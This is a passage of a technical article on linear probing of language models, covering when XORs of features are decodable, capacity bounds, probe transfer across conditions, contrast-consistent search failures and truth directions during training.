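Every neuron in the trained network had a substantial weight on every input, unlike in the sparse construction from the theory. Each weight took one of two values, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. About three quarters of the weights were positive, in no apparent pattern. For any two inputs a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four groups by the signs of their weights on a and b. The group "+−", for example, has a positive weight on a and a negative weight on b.

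Each neuron adds its weights for the inputs that are present, adds a constant of 0.05, and outputs zero if the total is negative. Ignoring all other inputs, the outputs are:

| a | b | ++ | +− | −+ | −− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear readout can turn these four columns into any function f of a and b. Only the "++" neurons are active when both inputs are present, so the bottom row fixes their weight. Each row above it then fixes one more:

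w₊₊ = f(1,1) / 0.25

w₊₋ = f(1,0) / 0.15 − w₊₊

w₋₊ = f(0,1) / 0.15 − w₊₊

w₋₋ = f(0,0) / 0.05 − w₊₊ − w₊₋ − w₋₊

Four of the sixteen functions have these readouts:

| Function | ++ | +− | −+ | −− | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 | 6.8 |
| a AND b | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 8.0 |
| a OR b | 4 | 8/3 | 8/3 | −28/3 | 10.8 |
| a XOR b | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 | 16.3 |

When only a is present, for instance, the XOR readout gives 20/3 × 0.15 = 1. When both are present, all three groups it uses are inactive, and it gives 0. The paper's appendix swaps the weights of the two mixed groups in the readout for a, so with the paper's own truth table, that readout gives b.

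The network learned only ANDs, but a linear probe can also decode XOR from the same neurons. The probe needs larger weights for XOR than for *a* alone. Their norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) is 2.4 times as large.

The gap widens when we divide each group's weight among its neurons. With three quarters of the weights positive, only one neuron in sixteen belongs to "−−", the group that XOR depends on most. Across individual neurons, the XOR readout has about 3.5 times the norm of the readout for a. If every neuron has equal, independent noise, the XOR signal is also about 3.5 times as noisy.

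This combines the two families of explanation, because training rewards some Boolean function of a and b, and the XOR comes with it. It could also explain XORs of unrelated features. Spreading a computation over more neurons averages out more of the noise, so a network that computes two separate sets of ANDs might use all its neurons for both. A probe could then combine a feature from one set with a feature from the other. Newgas's experiment doesn't test this step, because he trained the network on every pair.

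The result also depends on few inputs being present at once. When Newgas made ten or more of the 100 inputs present, networks sometimes learned a cruder solution, especially if they had no more neurons than inputs: they output roughly 0.4(a + b) for every pair. Such a network hasn't learned any interaction between a and b, so it doesn't help an XOR probe beat the OR baseline.

### Random neurons do nearly as well

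Newgas then froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights followed a similar pattern, and the learned two-value weights improved the loss over random ones only by a constant factor. Random weights are also positive or negative, so they sort the neurons into the same four groups for every pair of inputs.

Theory supports this. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni's group showed that suitable random MLP layers make all pairwise ANDs readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons. Members of the group also trained a small network on all pairwise XORs and found that its error and that of a frozen random layer were similarly small, though they called the evidence weak.

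The number of active features explains the apparent conflict between these findings and the failure of random layers on vectors of +1s and −1s. In Newgas's network, at most three inputs affect a neuron at once, so a and b make up most of what it receives. In the ±1 vectors, every feature always contributes, so any two are only a small part of the total. In the shuffled LLaMA-2-13B, the signals from "Alice" and "not" may have been too weak at the full stop. A trained model could make XORs decodable just by delivering a few features to its MLPs as strong, clean signals, even if the MLPs' weights were unrelated to those features.

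### How many XORs fit into an activation?

Whatever produces the XORs, a LLaMA-2-13B activation can linearly represent every multi-way XOR of a set of basic features only if the set has at most 24 features. This limit comes from Forster's theorem, and *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) outlines the proof.

For n basic features, there are N = 2ⁿ combinations and, counting single features and the constant function, equally many XORs. If the activation and probe vectors each have k numbers, including one for the probe's constant, the argument has three steps:

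1. Forster showed that a linear transformation can spread the activation vectors evenly in all directions without changing any probe's answers. After scaling all vectors to length 1, the squared dot products of any probe with the N activations add up to N/k.
2. No dot product of two such vectors is larger than 1 in size, so each is at least as large in size as its square. Over all N probes, the sizes therefore add up to at least N²/k.
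3. If every probe is always right, this total can't exceed N times the spectral norm of the table of correct answers, which is 2^(n/2).

So N²/k ≤ N × 2^(n/2), which gives k ≥ 2^(n/2).

The limit of 24 seems to contradict another theorem. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that the number of features a layer can store and make linearly readable grows exponentially with its width. If at most k of m features are present at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough, which they proved is close to the minimum.

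The construction gives each feature a random direction. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each feature present interferes only slightly with reading another. By the paper's formula, about 4,100 dimensions are enough to read any of a million features with an error below one half when at most four are present.

The theorems are compatible because Garg and colleagues assume that few features are present, and multi-way XORs break this assumption. If any basic feature is present, exactly half of all possible XORs are true. With 30 basic features, that is more than 500 million true XORs.

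Sparse basic features raise the limit of 24 but don't remove it. Suppose that exactly one of n features is present in each input. A multi-way XOR is then true when it combines the feature that is present, so the XORs together cover every possible labelling of the n possible inputs. A linear probe with 5,121 adjustable numbers can't fit every labelling of more than 5,121 inputs. A layer might store a million sparse features, but linear probes couldn't decode all their XORs.

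XORs of pairs require much less capacity. When three of 1,000 features are present, 2,991 of the pairwise XORs are true, but only three of the pairwise ANDs are. The network can store the sparse ANDs, and a linear probe can then compute each XOR as a + b − 2ab, where ab is the AND of a and b.

A probe can decode the ANDs even if the network doesn't store them. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions are enough to read every pairwise AND from the basic features alone. For a million features with a random 20 present, their formula gives about 3,200 dimensions. But this method thresholds a weighted sum, which can't produce XOR, so the network still has to compute some interaction for each pair before a probe can decode the XOR.

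Forster's bound assumes that probes make no mistakes, but real probes do. Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, showed that if a fixed share of errors is acceptable, the number of dimensions needed for all the XORs of n features grows much more slowly, roughly as n^(c√n) for some unknown constant c. This makes no practical difference here. If c is 1, the new bound is lower than Forster's only above 256 features, and at 256 both bounds are already 2¹²⁸ dimensions.

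### Which predictions have researchers tested?

Few of the predictions that could separate these accounts have been put to the test on language models. The available results mostly fit several accounts at once:

| Prediction | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Random weights alone make XORs decodable | One shuffled copy of LLaMA-2-13B failed to beat the OR baseline |
| XORs are less salient than basic features | Marks found this in his city data, but both families predict it |
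| The direction for "Alice" changes when "not" is present | Marks's probes still worked after he removed the average effect of "not", which requires such a change |
| Every pair of decodable features has a decodable XOR | The attempt with names and review sentiment reached at most 75% |
| XORs fade as they combine more features | No published test |
| Compressing a model removes its unneeded XORs | No published test |
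| Removing an unneeded XOR harms the model | No published test |

Interference would explain the change in the direction for "Alice", but so would the model computing the XOR for a purpose. The tentative result for names and sentiment fits interference slightly better, because a side effect can easily be too weak to decode for some pairs.

An experiment on XORs of three features would be easy, since it needs only one more varied word in each sentence. The probe would have to beat 75%, the best linear score for three balanced features, and should also be compared with a baseline that has access to the pairwise XORs. If three-way XORs turned out to be as salient as pairwise ones, that would be evidence against both the interference account and Shah's reply to Marks.

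Interference also predicts that the XOR depends on the heads and neurons that a and b share. A researcher could switch those off and check whether the XOR disappears while a and b remain decodable. The participant who proposed the interference account suggested a similar test, but warned that switching off too much could also destroy an XOR that the model computes because it is useful. No one has yet found a clear example of Newgas's shared circuit in a real language model.

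## Does a probe still work when an unrelated feature changes?

Marks doubted the arbitrary-XOR claim partly because, if it were true, linear probes should fail when an unrelated feature changed. Let a be "the statement is true" and b be "the sentence starts with Alice". Suppose a probe for a is trained only on sentences that start with "Bob". Then b is always false and a⊕b always equals a, so the labels don't determine which of the two the probe learns. In sentences that start with "Alice", a⊕b is always the opposite of a, so a probe that had learned only a would score 100% on them and one that had learned only a⊕b would score 0%.

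A real probe learns a mixture of the two, and its score on the new sentences depends on how strongly the activations encode each one.

### What the probe learns

Let a, b and their XOR, x, each be +1 when true and −1 when false. Then x = a when b is false, and x = −a when b is true. Suppose the activation encodes a with strength s_a along one direction and x with strength s_x along a perpendicular direction. Every direction also has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The direction for b is perpendicular to both, so we can ignore it.

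1. In training, b is false. The true statements centre on the point (s_a, s_x) and the false ones on (−s_a, −s_x). The noise is equal in all directions, so the best flat boundary lies midway between the centres, at a right angle to the line that joins them. The probe's weights therefore point along (s_a, s_x).
2. With weights scaled to length 1, the probe's average output for a true statement is √(s_a² + s_x²). Its accuracy is Φ(√(s_a² + s_x²)/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.
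3. When b becomes true, x changes sign and the true statements centre on (s_a, −s_x). The average output drops to (s_a² − s_x²)/√(s_a² + s_x²), and the accuracy is Φ((s_a² − s_x²)/(σ√(s_a² + s_x²))).

With σ = 1, the formulas give:

| s_a | s_x | Accuracy, b false (as in training) | Accuracy, b true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
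| 2 | 2 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

When the model represents the XOR more strongly, the probe scores slightly higher on held-out sentences like those it was trained on, because the XOR gives it a second signal for the label. An ordinary test set therefore can't reveal the problem.

### The argument about salience

Marks assumed at first that a, b and a⊕b are equally salient, which gives the 50% in the table. But he knew that probes usually do better. They often work on new data and get gradually worse as it moves further from the training data. He therefore had evidence that XORs are decodable and that probes generalise, and an argument that the two were incompatible.

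Shah thought the argument failed because basic features are more salient than XORs. He replied that if a is twice as strong as a⊕b, a still outweighs the XOR after b flips, so the probe classifies every input correctly with slightly less confidence. According to the formula, this is true without noise, because the probe's average output falls to three fifths of its earlier value but keeps its sign. With the noise in the table, the smaller output lowers accuracy by about eight points.

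Marks's observations mostly support Shah's view. A truth probe trained on the "Alice" sentences worked well on the "Bob" sentences, and "Alice XOR not" had low salience in the same data.

Marks accepted that a difference in salience would reduce the problem, but pointed out that it wouldn't remove it. Many weak XORs could matter as much as one strong XOR. Suppose 100 unrelated features are constant in the training data, and the XOR of a with each of them is a tenth as strong as a (s_a = 2 and s_x = 0.2). The probe then scores 99.8% in training. Its score falls to 99.5% if 10 of the features flip, 92.1% if 50 flip, and 50% if all of them flip. This gradual decline resembles the one Marks described, although ordinary correlations between features could also produce it.

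Shah and Marks also disagreed about whether the problem was new. Shah compared it to a game-playing agent that trained among monsters, learned to value shields, and then had to play without monsters. Marks replied that such failures usually happen because of a correlation in training, as between shields and high scores, whereas a probe can pick up a⊕b even when a has no correlation with any basic feature. Shah would have called that a correlation between a and a⊕b. Marks thought the difference mattered in practice because he didn't see how anyone could control for every Boolean function of every unwanted feature.

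To keep XORs uncorrelated with a feature a in the training data, a researcher has to know which other features to vary, but she doesn't have to balance each of their combinations separately. If b is true in half the training sentences, independently of a, then a⊕b is uncorrelated with a. If c is also true in half of them, independently of both a and b, then a⊕b⊕c is uncorrelated with a as well.

### A distractor word that displaced the truth

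In one method, XORs did clear harm. Burns and others introduced contrast-consistent search in 2023 to find out what a language model knows without using any labels. This would be useful for questions to which researchers don't know the answers. The method works as follows:

1. Write every question in two versions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call them x⁺ and x⁻.
2. Record the model's activation for each version. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and divide by their standard deviation, then do the same for "No". This removes the direction that shows which word came last.
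3. Train a linear probe p to make the following loss as small as possible, summed over all questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

4. Answer "yes" to a question if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above one half.

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from giving every statement a probability of one half. Without the normalisation in step 2, a probe could reach zero loss just by detecting the word "Yes".

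Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss isn't specific to knowledge. For any yes/no feature h of the questions, however arbitrary, a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version has zero loss. The method's answers are then the values of h.

This probe computes the XOR of h and "ends in No". The probe the method is meant to find has the same form, with "the answer is yes" in place of h. The normalisation removes the direction for "ends in No" but not its XORs. As Shah pointed out, it isn't clear how more normalisation could remove the unwanted XORs without also removing the wanted one.

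The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested which ones the method finds. They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked whether film reviews were positive. The method did well with ordinary prompts. They then added "banana" or "shed" at random to each prompt, the test that Marks and Shah later discussed, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. They trained 50 probes from different random starting points, and a substantial number identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

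This puzzled Marks, because a probe that detects only "Banana" gives both versions of a question the same output. Its average loss would be 1.5, while a probe that always outputs one half has a loss of 0.25. Shah answered that the probe had learned the XOR. The scores support him. The method answers "yes" when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻), so its answers can track "Banana" only if the difference between the two activations depends on that word. Dividing the two groups by different standard deviations could create a slight dependence, but the top principal component of the differences also separated "Banana" from "Shed", so the dependence was large.

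A more realistic distractor had the same effect. When the prompt described Alice as an expert and included her randomly assigned opinion of the review, the method predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may have detected whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched, which is an XOR of two words, rather than Alice's opinion itself.

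In another experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question, but the prompt explained that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes then predicted her wrong answers for texts about companies but remained accurate on other topics.

XORs might explain some of the method's successes. If a review contains "great", a prompt that ends with "the sentiment of this review is positive" is usually correct, and one that ends with "negative" instead is usually wrong. Marks suggested that a small model could therefore score well by computing XORs of single words, without representing truth.

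Farquhar and colleagues also trained logistic regressions on the correct answers, and these worked well throughout the experiments. The formulas predict this, because both distractor words occurred in the training data, independently of the sentiment. Only features that don't vary in the training data, or that vary together with the label, can mislead a supervised probe. Shah concluded that he would almost always use labels.

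### Truth probes and the word "not"

Marks's truth probes worked much worse when he trained them on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. The formulas predict poor generalization here because the XOR of "is true" and "contains not" (whether the city is in the named country) is useful to a model and likely to be strong.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already seen this in the activations of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for negated statements about cities was opposite to the direction for plain ones. The two directions were at right angles deeper in the model and lined up in later layers.

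All three arrangements follow from the relative strengths of the truth and its XOR with "not". The direction from false to true is (s_a, s_x) for plain statements and (s_a, −s_x) for negated ones, so the cosine of the angle between them is

(s_a² − s_x²)/(s_a² + s_x²)

This is close to −1 when the XOR dominates, 0 when the strengths are equal and close to 1 when truth dominates. Marks and Tegmark give a similar explanation, in which the pattern depends on whether "truth" or a feature such as "close association" is more salient.

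The unrelated feature could also be how probable the text is. For plain city statements, the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85. For negated ones the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the statement false.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) found the same two directions in language models of several families and sizes. A general truth direction points from false to true for both plain and negated statements, and a polarity-sensitive direction reverses when the statement contains "not". A researcher with labels for both kinds of statement can calculate the two directions separately, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does. In this calculation, t_A is the average activation of true plain statements minus that of false plain statements, and t_N is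 the same difference for negated statements. The sum t_A + t_N points along the general direction because the XOR cancels, and the difference t_A − t_N points along the polarity-sensitive direction because truth cancels.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that at layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. If these shares are proportional to s_x² and s_a², the cosine at layer 7 is about −0.6, so a probe trained on plain statements should get most negated ones wrong. This agrees with the reversed rankings the paper found in early layers.

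Training on even a few negated statements improves a probe's accuracy on them. Marks and Tegmark recommend a simple probe that takes the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. If a share q of the training statements is negated, the XOR's part of this difference shrinks from s_x to (1 − 2q)s_x. With s_a = 2, s_x = 1 and σ = 1, accuracy on negated statements is 91.0% when none of the training statements are negated, 93.1% when a tenth are, 95.5% when a quarter are and 97.7% when half are.

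*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer from plain to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. That fits the formulas, in which s_a and s_x are properties of the activations. But the paper counts transfer as successful whenever the AUROC is above 0.5, which requires only that truth be slightly stronger than its XOR, so a probe can pass and still be of little use.

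### Transfer across conditions as a test

Ordinary held-out data can't detect a reliance on a⊕b, but researchers can test for it by holding out one value of b. Neuroscientists already had a measure for this, which Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) called cross-condition generalisation performance in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. To compute it for a feature, a researcher trains a linear classifier on some combinations of the other features, tests it on the remaining combinations, and averages the scores over every choice of training combinations.

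They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it, and correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. The rules for all four images changed from time to time without warning. The four images and two sets of rules, or contexts, gave eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Each split is a yes/no feature that a classifier might decode.

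Classifiers could decode nearly all 35 features, but few of them transferred across conditions. In one region of the prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, a classifier decoded the context with about 90% accuracy but performed at chance across conditions. Before the image appeared, transfer for context was lower in all three brain regions on trials where the monkeys went on to make a mistake, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not differ significantly.

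Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. All 35 splits of the eight digits could be decoded from its last hidden layer with close to 100% accuracy, so decodability alone would not have shown which features the network had learned to distinguish. Only the two splits that the network had learned to report transferred better than chance.

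The test also distinguishes a from a⊕b. Where b is false, the two features have the same labels, so probes trained there for a and for a⊕b are identical. Where b is true, the labels are opposite, so the probe's accuracies for the two features add up to 100%. In the example with s_a = 2 and s_x = 1, the probe scores 91% for a and 9% for a⊕b. The probe can therefore transfer well across b for at most one of the two features, even if ordinary probes decode both almost perfectly.

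The stronger feature is the one that transfers, and it may not be the one the researcher called basic. Even an XOR can transfer well if representing it helps the model do the task. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, adapted the monkeys' task to text for Llama and Qwen models. The model sees a made-up word such as "baf", answers "left" or "right" and is told what it has earned. At unannounced points, all the correct answers reverse, so the context is the XOR of a word's original correct answer and its current one. In sessions where the models adapted to a reversal after a single mistake, probes decoded the context with 86% accuracy, and with 85% accuracy on words left out of the probe's training. In the other sessions, the figures were 79% and 75%.

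When Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on sequences from the task, ordinary decoding of the context rose from 75% to 87%, but performance across conditions rose only from 59% to 67%. Reporting the ordinary decoding results alone would have overstated how consistently the models encode the context.

Researchers can also test a probe on a type of example it wasn't trained on, which changes many features at once. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on one grammatical phenomenon and tested them on others. Most still worked, but accuracy was on average 14.0% higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena when the probes read the critical region of the sentence, and 6.6% higher when they read its final region. The probes evidently used both a general signal and signals specific to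 each phenomenon.

When a probe fails to transfer, a new threshold can sometimes fix it. If the direction for b overlaps with the probe's weights, flipping b moves every activation towards the same side of the boundary. Accuracy can then fall to 50% even though the probe still ranks the examples correctly. In that case the AUROC stays high, and a new threshold restores the accuracy. But if a⊕b is as strong as a, the AUROC falls to 0.5, and no threshold helps.

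A label that can be read from the text also transfers between contexts, so good transfer isn't evidence that the model computed the feature. In Zeng and Wang's experiments, the identity of the made-up word, which appeared in the prompt, transferred with 99% accuracy whether or not the model had worked out the rules.

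## When during training do computed features appear?

A made-up word in a prompt is easy to decode at any stage of training, because even an untrained network's activations preserve information about its input. A computed feature needs learned weights, so it should become decodable only after some training. Researchers can look for when this happens using published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, from step 0, before any training, to step 143,000. At each step, the model processes about two million tokens and its weights are updated once.

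A researcher runs the same sentences through every checkpoint, trains a new probe on each set of activations, and plots held-out accuracy against the training step. Each checkpoint needs its own probe because the direction that encodes a feature can change during training, so a probe trained at step 10,000 may fail at step 20,000 even if the feature is as easy to decode as before.

A researcher who tracks a probe's score during training also has to plot the baselines. A bag-of-words classifier gives the same score at every step, because the text doesn't change. The scores on the control task and the embedding layer and the baseline for XOR do change, because they depend on the model's vectors. The checkpoint at step 0 provides an untrained network for comparison, but only for one random initialization.

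### The baseline for XOR rises with a and b

As with the sentiment of the Amazon reviews, the OR baseline is below 75% when a or b is hard to decode, and early in training both often are. If a probe decodes a with accuracy A and b with accuracy B, and the errors are independent, then on balanced data the rule "a or b" scores

1/2 + (2A − 1)(2B − 1)/4

The formula gives 50% when either feature is at chance and 75% when both are perfect. A real linear probe adds the raw signals without first rounding each to yes or no, so it does slightly worse. With normally distributed noise and A = B = 90%, the probe reaches 63%, compared with 66% from the formula.

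Invented numbers for one training run show why this matters:

| Step | Accuracy on a | Accuracy on b | "a or b" baseline | XOR probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 70% | 56% | 55% |
| 4,000 | 95% | 90% | 68% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99% | 74% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 99% | 74% | 88% |

Between step 0 and step 10,000, accuracy on XOR rises by 24 points, entirely because a and b become easier to decode. Someone who compared the probe with chance would conclude that the model computed XOR by about step 4,000. The model has computed an interaction between a and b only by step 30,000, when the probe's accuracy is well above 75%. A lower score can also be evidence of an interaction if a and b are still hard to decode, but the researcher then needs to know A and B at that checkpoint.

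Probes could decode both "Alice" and "not" in Marks's shuffled copy of LLaMA-2-13B. For single words, accuracy may therefore start close to 75% in an untrained model, and the early part of the curve may be missing.

### An XOR in Pythia-70m

Apparently only one person has followed an XOR probe through a language model's training, and they reported the result in a comment in the forum discussion, with a link to a video. The participant who proposed the interference account had predicted that probes would score above 50% on XORs even in small models. In the commenter's tests on Pythia-70m, probe accuracy passed the 75% baseline only in the last layer and at step 16,000, about a ninth of the way through training.

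This is very weak evidence. The comment doesn't name the features or give the size of the test set, the margin above 75% or the accuracy on a and b. It is also unclear whether the probe stayed above 75% after step 16,000 or exceeded it only at that step. Pythia-70m has six layers, so testing 20 checkpoints would produce 120 scores, and one high score could easily be luck.

### Loaded words before meaning in context

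The most detailed checkpoint study with text baselines is about moral language. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at 37 checkpoints from step 0 to 36,000. The main data set had 240 pairs of sentences that differ in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probes used the average activation over all tokens in a sentence. Their mean accuracy across the 16 layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then barely changed.

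A probe can separate such pairs by recognising "betrayed". Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 more pairs in which the verb stays the same and a milder word changes the moral meaning. One person lies to her parents "to protect" her brother, and in the other version "to humiliate" him. Another gives his last bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. Two further data sets tested sentiment and grammar. The study defines a feature's onset as the first checkpoint at which mean accuracy reaches 70%:

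| Difference within the pair | Bag-of-words | Onset | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | 86% | Step 1,000 | 76% | 96% |
| Positive or negative adjective | 80% | Step 2,000 | 79% | 98% |
| Moral meaning from context | 63% | Step 5,000 | 71% | 77% |
| Grammatical or not | 59% | Step 6,000 | 72% | 77% |

The features appear in the order of their bag-of-words scores, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. The fixed 70% threshold makes the two early onsets misleading. At step 1,000, the probe for loaded words was still ten points below a classifier that only counts words, which it overtook between steps 1,000 and 4,000. At onset, the sentiment probe was just below its text baseline, while the probes for the two later features were above theirs.

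The order of the last two is also uncertain. The onset for moral meaning in context is an average over four random splits of the data, which gave steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The onset for grammar comes from a single split.

Transfer tests give better evidence that the model combines words. The context pairs fall into four constructions, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles in the sentence. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of them and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrast words with the others. In the fully trained model, after 2.2 trillion tokens, the probe scored 0.848 on average and a bag-of-words classifier scored 0.598. In the early checkpoints, transfer accuracy was 0.55 at step 0, 0.67 at step 2,000, 0.78 at step 5,000 and about 0.82 from step 9,000 on.

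By this measure, the probe for meaning in context beat its text baseline by step 2,000, perhaps as early as the probe for loaded words beat its own. The two curves are not fully comparable because the onset figures are averages over all layers, but the claim that loaded words come first still depends on where the threshold is set.

A bag-of-words classifier is also a weak baseline for a transfer test, because it treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated words. A probe could beat it by using the model's vectors for pleasant and unpleasant words, even if the model didn't relate those words to the rest of the sentence. Pleasantness can't fully explain the transfer, because "hungry" is an unpleasant word on the moral side of its pair, and transfer was at least 0.80 for every construction. But some other property of single words might carry over. A probe on the average of the tokens' starting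 vectors would be a stronger baseline.

Reblitz-Richardson describes three further controls but did not run them. One would hold out all pairs with a given loaded word, another would reword the test sentences, and the third would break the link between the label and surface features such as sentence length. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the transfer result makes the first and third unnecessary. That argument applies to the context pairs, but the loaded-word probe might still have learned each word separately.

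### What changes after accuracy levels off

Once a probe scores 95%, its accuracy can't show much further change. Reblitz-Richardson proposes measuring how much noise the probe tolerates. The procedure adds normally distributed noise to every number in the test activations, increasing the standard deviation σ in steps from 0.1 to 100. The critical noise is the first σ at which accuracy falls below 60%. A layer with low critical noise is called fragile.

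If the probe's weight vector has length 1 and a sentence lies at distance m from the boundary, the noise leaves it on the correct side with probability Φ(m/σ). When all sentences are at the same distance, accuracy drops below 60% once σ exceeds about 4m. Critical noise therefore measures how far the activations are from the boundary, and that distance can keep growing long after every sentence is on the correct side.

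But distance also depends on the scale of the activations. If all of a model's activations doubled, the critical noise would double too, and the feature would be no clearer. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of the numbers in an activation grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. At the later checkpoints, late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. After Reblitz-Richardson divided each layer's activations by their typical size, the ratio was about two.

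Correcting for scale also removed the main change over training. Average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but the corrected value rose from 13.8 to 15.0. The paper recommends the raw measure for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer because it says scale matters only between layers. Its own result contradicts this, since the decline disappeared when scale was held constant. Judging by both noise tolerance and accuracy, little seems to have changed for this feature after step 4,000.

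A small difference remained after the correction in another experiment, which trained copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint further on three kinds of text. Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three copies, but corrected critical noise was 1.37 for the copy trained on repeated templates such as "Stealing is wrong", 1.75 for the one trained on fables, and 1.87 for the one trained on Darwin. The 95% interval for the difference between templates and fables barely excludes zero (0.01 to 0.91).

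### Which of six answers?

Probe results from early in training can be misleading on tasks other than XOR. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested whether Pythia models keep track of pairs introduced in the prompt. Each prompt lists six pairs, each linking a name to one of 25 possible task words, then adds distracting words and ends with a query such as "The task for lock is:". A linear probe on the last token is trained to predict the correct task word.

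A random guess among all 25 words is right 4% of the time. A probe that detects which six words are in the prompt, but not which one belongs to "lock", is right 17% of the time. So a rise from 4% to 17% could come from word detection alone, and only accuracy above 17% suggests that the model has linked "lock" to its word.

At a fixed middle layer, probe accuracy rose above this baseline in Pythia-1B, 1.4B and 6.9B and ended between 65% and 71%. The rank correlation between accuracy and training step was 0.89 for 1B, 0.96 for 6.9B and 1.00 for 1.4B, where accuracy increased at every checkpoint tested. Accuracy showed no clear trend in the 160M and 410M models and ended at or barely above one in six. The number of training steps alone therefore doesn't determine when a feature becomes decodable.

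Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded an earlier analysis because it used test accuracy to choose the best layer. They also report a rise in OLMo-2 models, but the code for those probes is missing, so nobody can check how they chose the layer.

The high scores may also depend on the wording of the prompt. On questions that Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly, one set of probes found the right word 23% of the time at step 1,000 and 83% at step 143,000. Probes trained on one wording and tested on another found the right word for only 14% of the final model's errors. These probes also used a different layer and had only 20 training examples per answer, so the change in wording may not explain the whole difference.

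### Truth appears after the facts

Truth can have the same structure as XOR. Take two cities in different countries. Pairing each with its own country gives two true statements, and swapping the countries gives two false ones. If each activation is just the sum of a city vector and a country vector, the two true activations have the same sum as the two false ones, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly. Averaging over all pairs of cities shows that the probe's accuracy can't exceed 75% on balanced data, however many cities there are.

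Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer and could watch this feature form. Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, drawn from 512 subjects and 512 attributes. In 99% of sequences both attributes are correct, and in the other 1% both are random. False statements therefore always come in pairs, so a network that detects the first can avoid a confident wrong prediction for the second.

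The assumption has some support in real text. In a corpus of news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance.

The network learned in two phases. It memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. A linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the network became less confident after a false statement. The reward for each phase helps to explain the order. Knowing the correct attribute saves up to log₂ 512 = 9 bits per prediction. If R is the share of true sequences, knowing whether the sequence is true saves about

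−R log₂ R − (1 − R) log₂(1 − R)

bits, which is only 0.08 when R = 0.99. Truth took longer to appear when false sequences were rarer.

Normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard length, is the nonlinear step that makes truth decodable in this network. Along the main direction of the learned vectors, a subject and its correct attribute are nearly opposite. Attention averages them, so a true pair lands close to zero while a false pair can land on either side, and a flat boundary can't separate the true pairs from the false ones.

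Suppose the activation also has a constant component of 1. A true pair might then give (1, 0), and false pairs (1, 2) and (1, −2). Dividing each vector by its length leaves the true one unchanged and turns the false ones into about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89). A threshold of 0.7 on the first component then separates true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes in the trained network did no better than guessing before this division.

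They also tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on groups of four factual statements in which the context was either all true or all false. A probe predicted which it was:

| Step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
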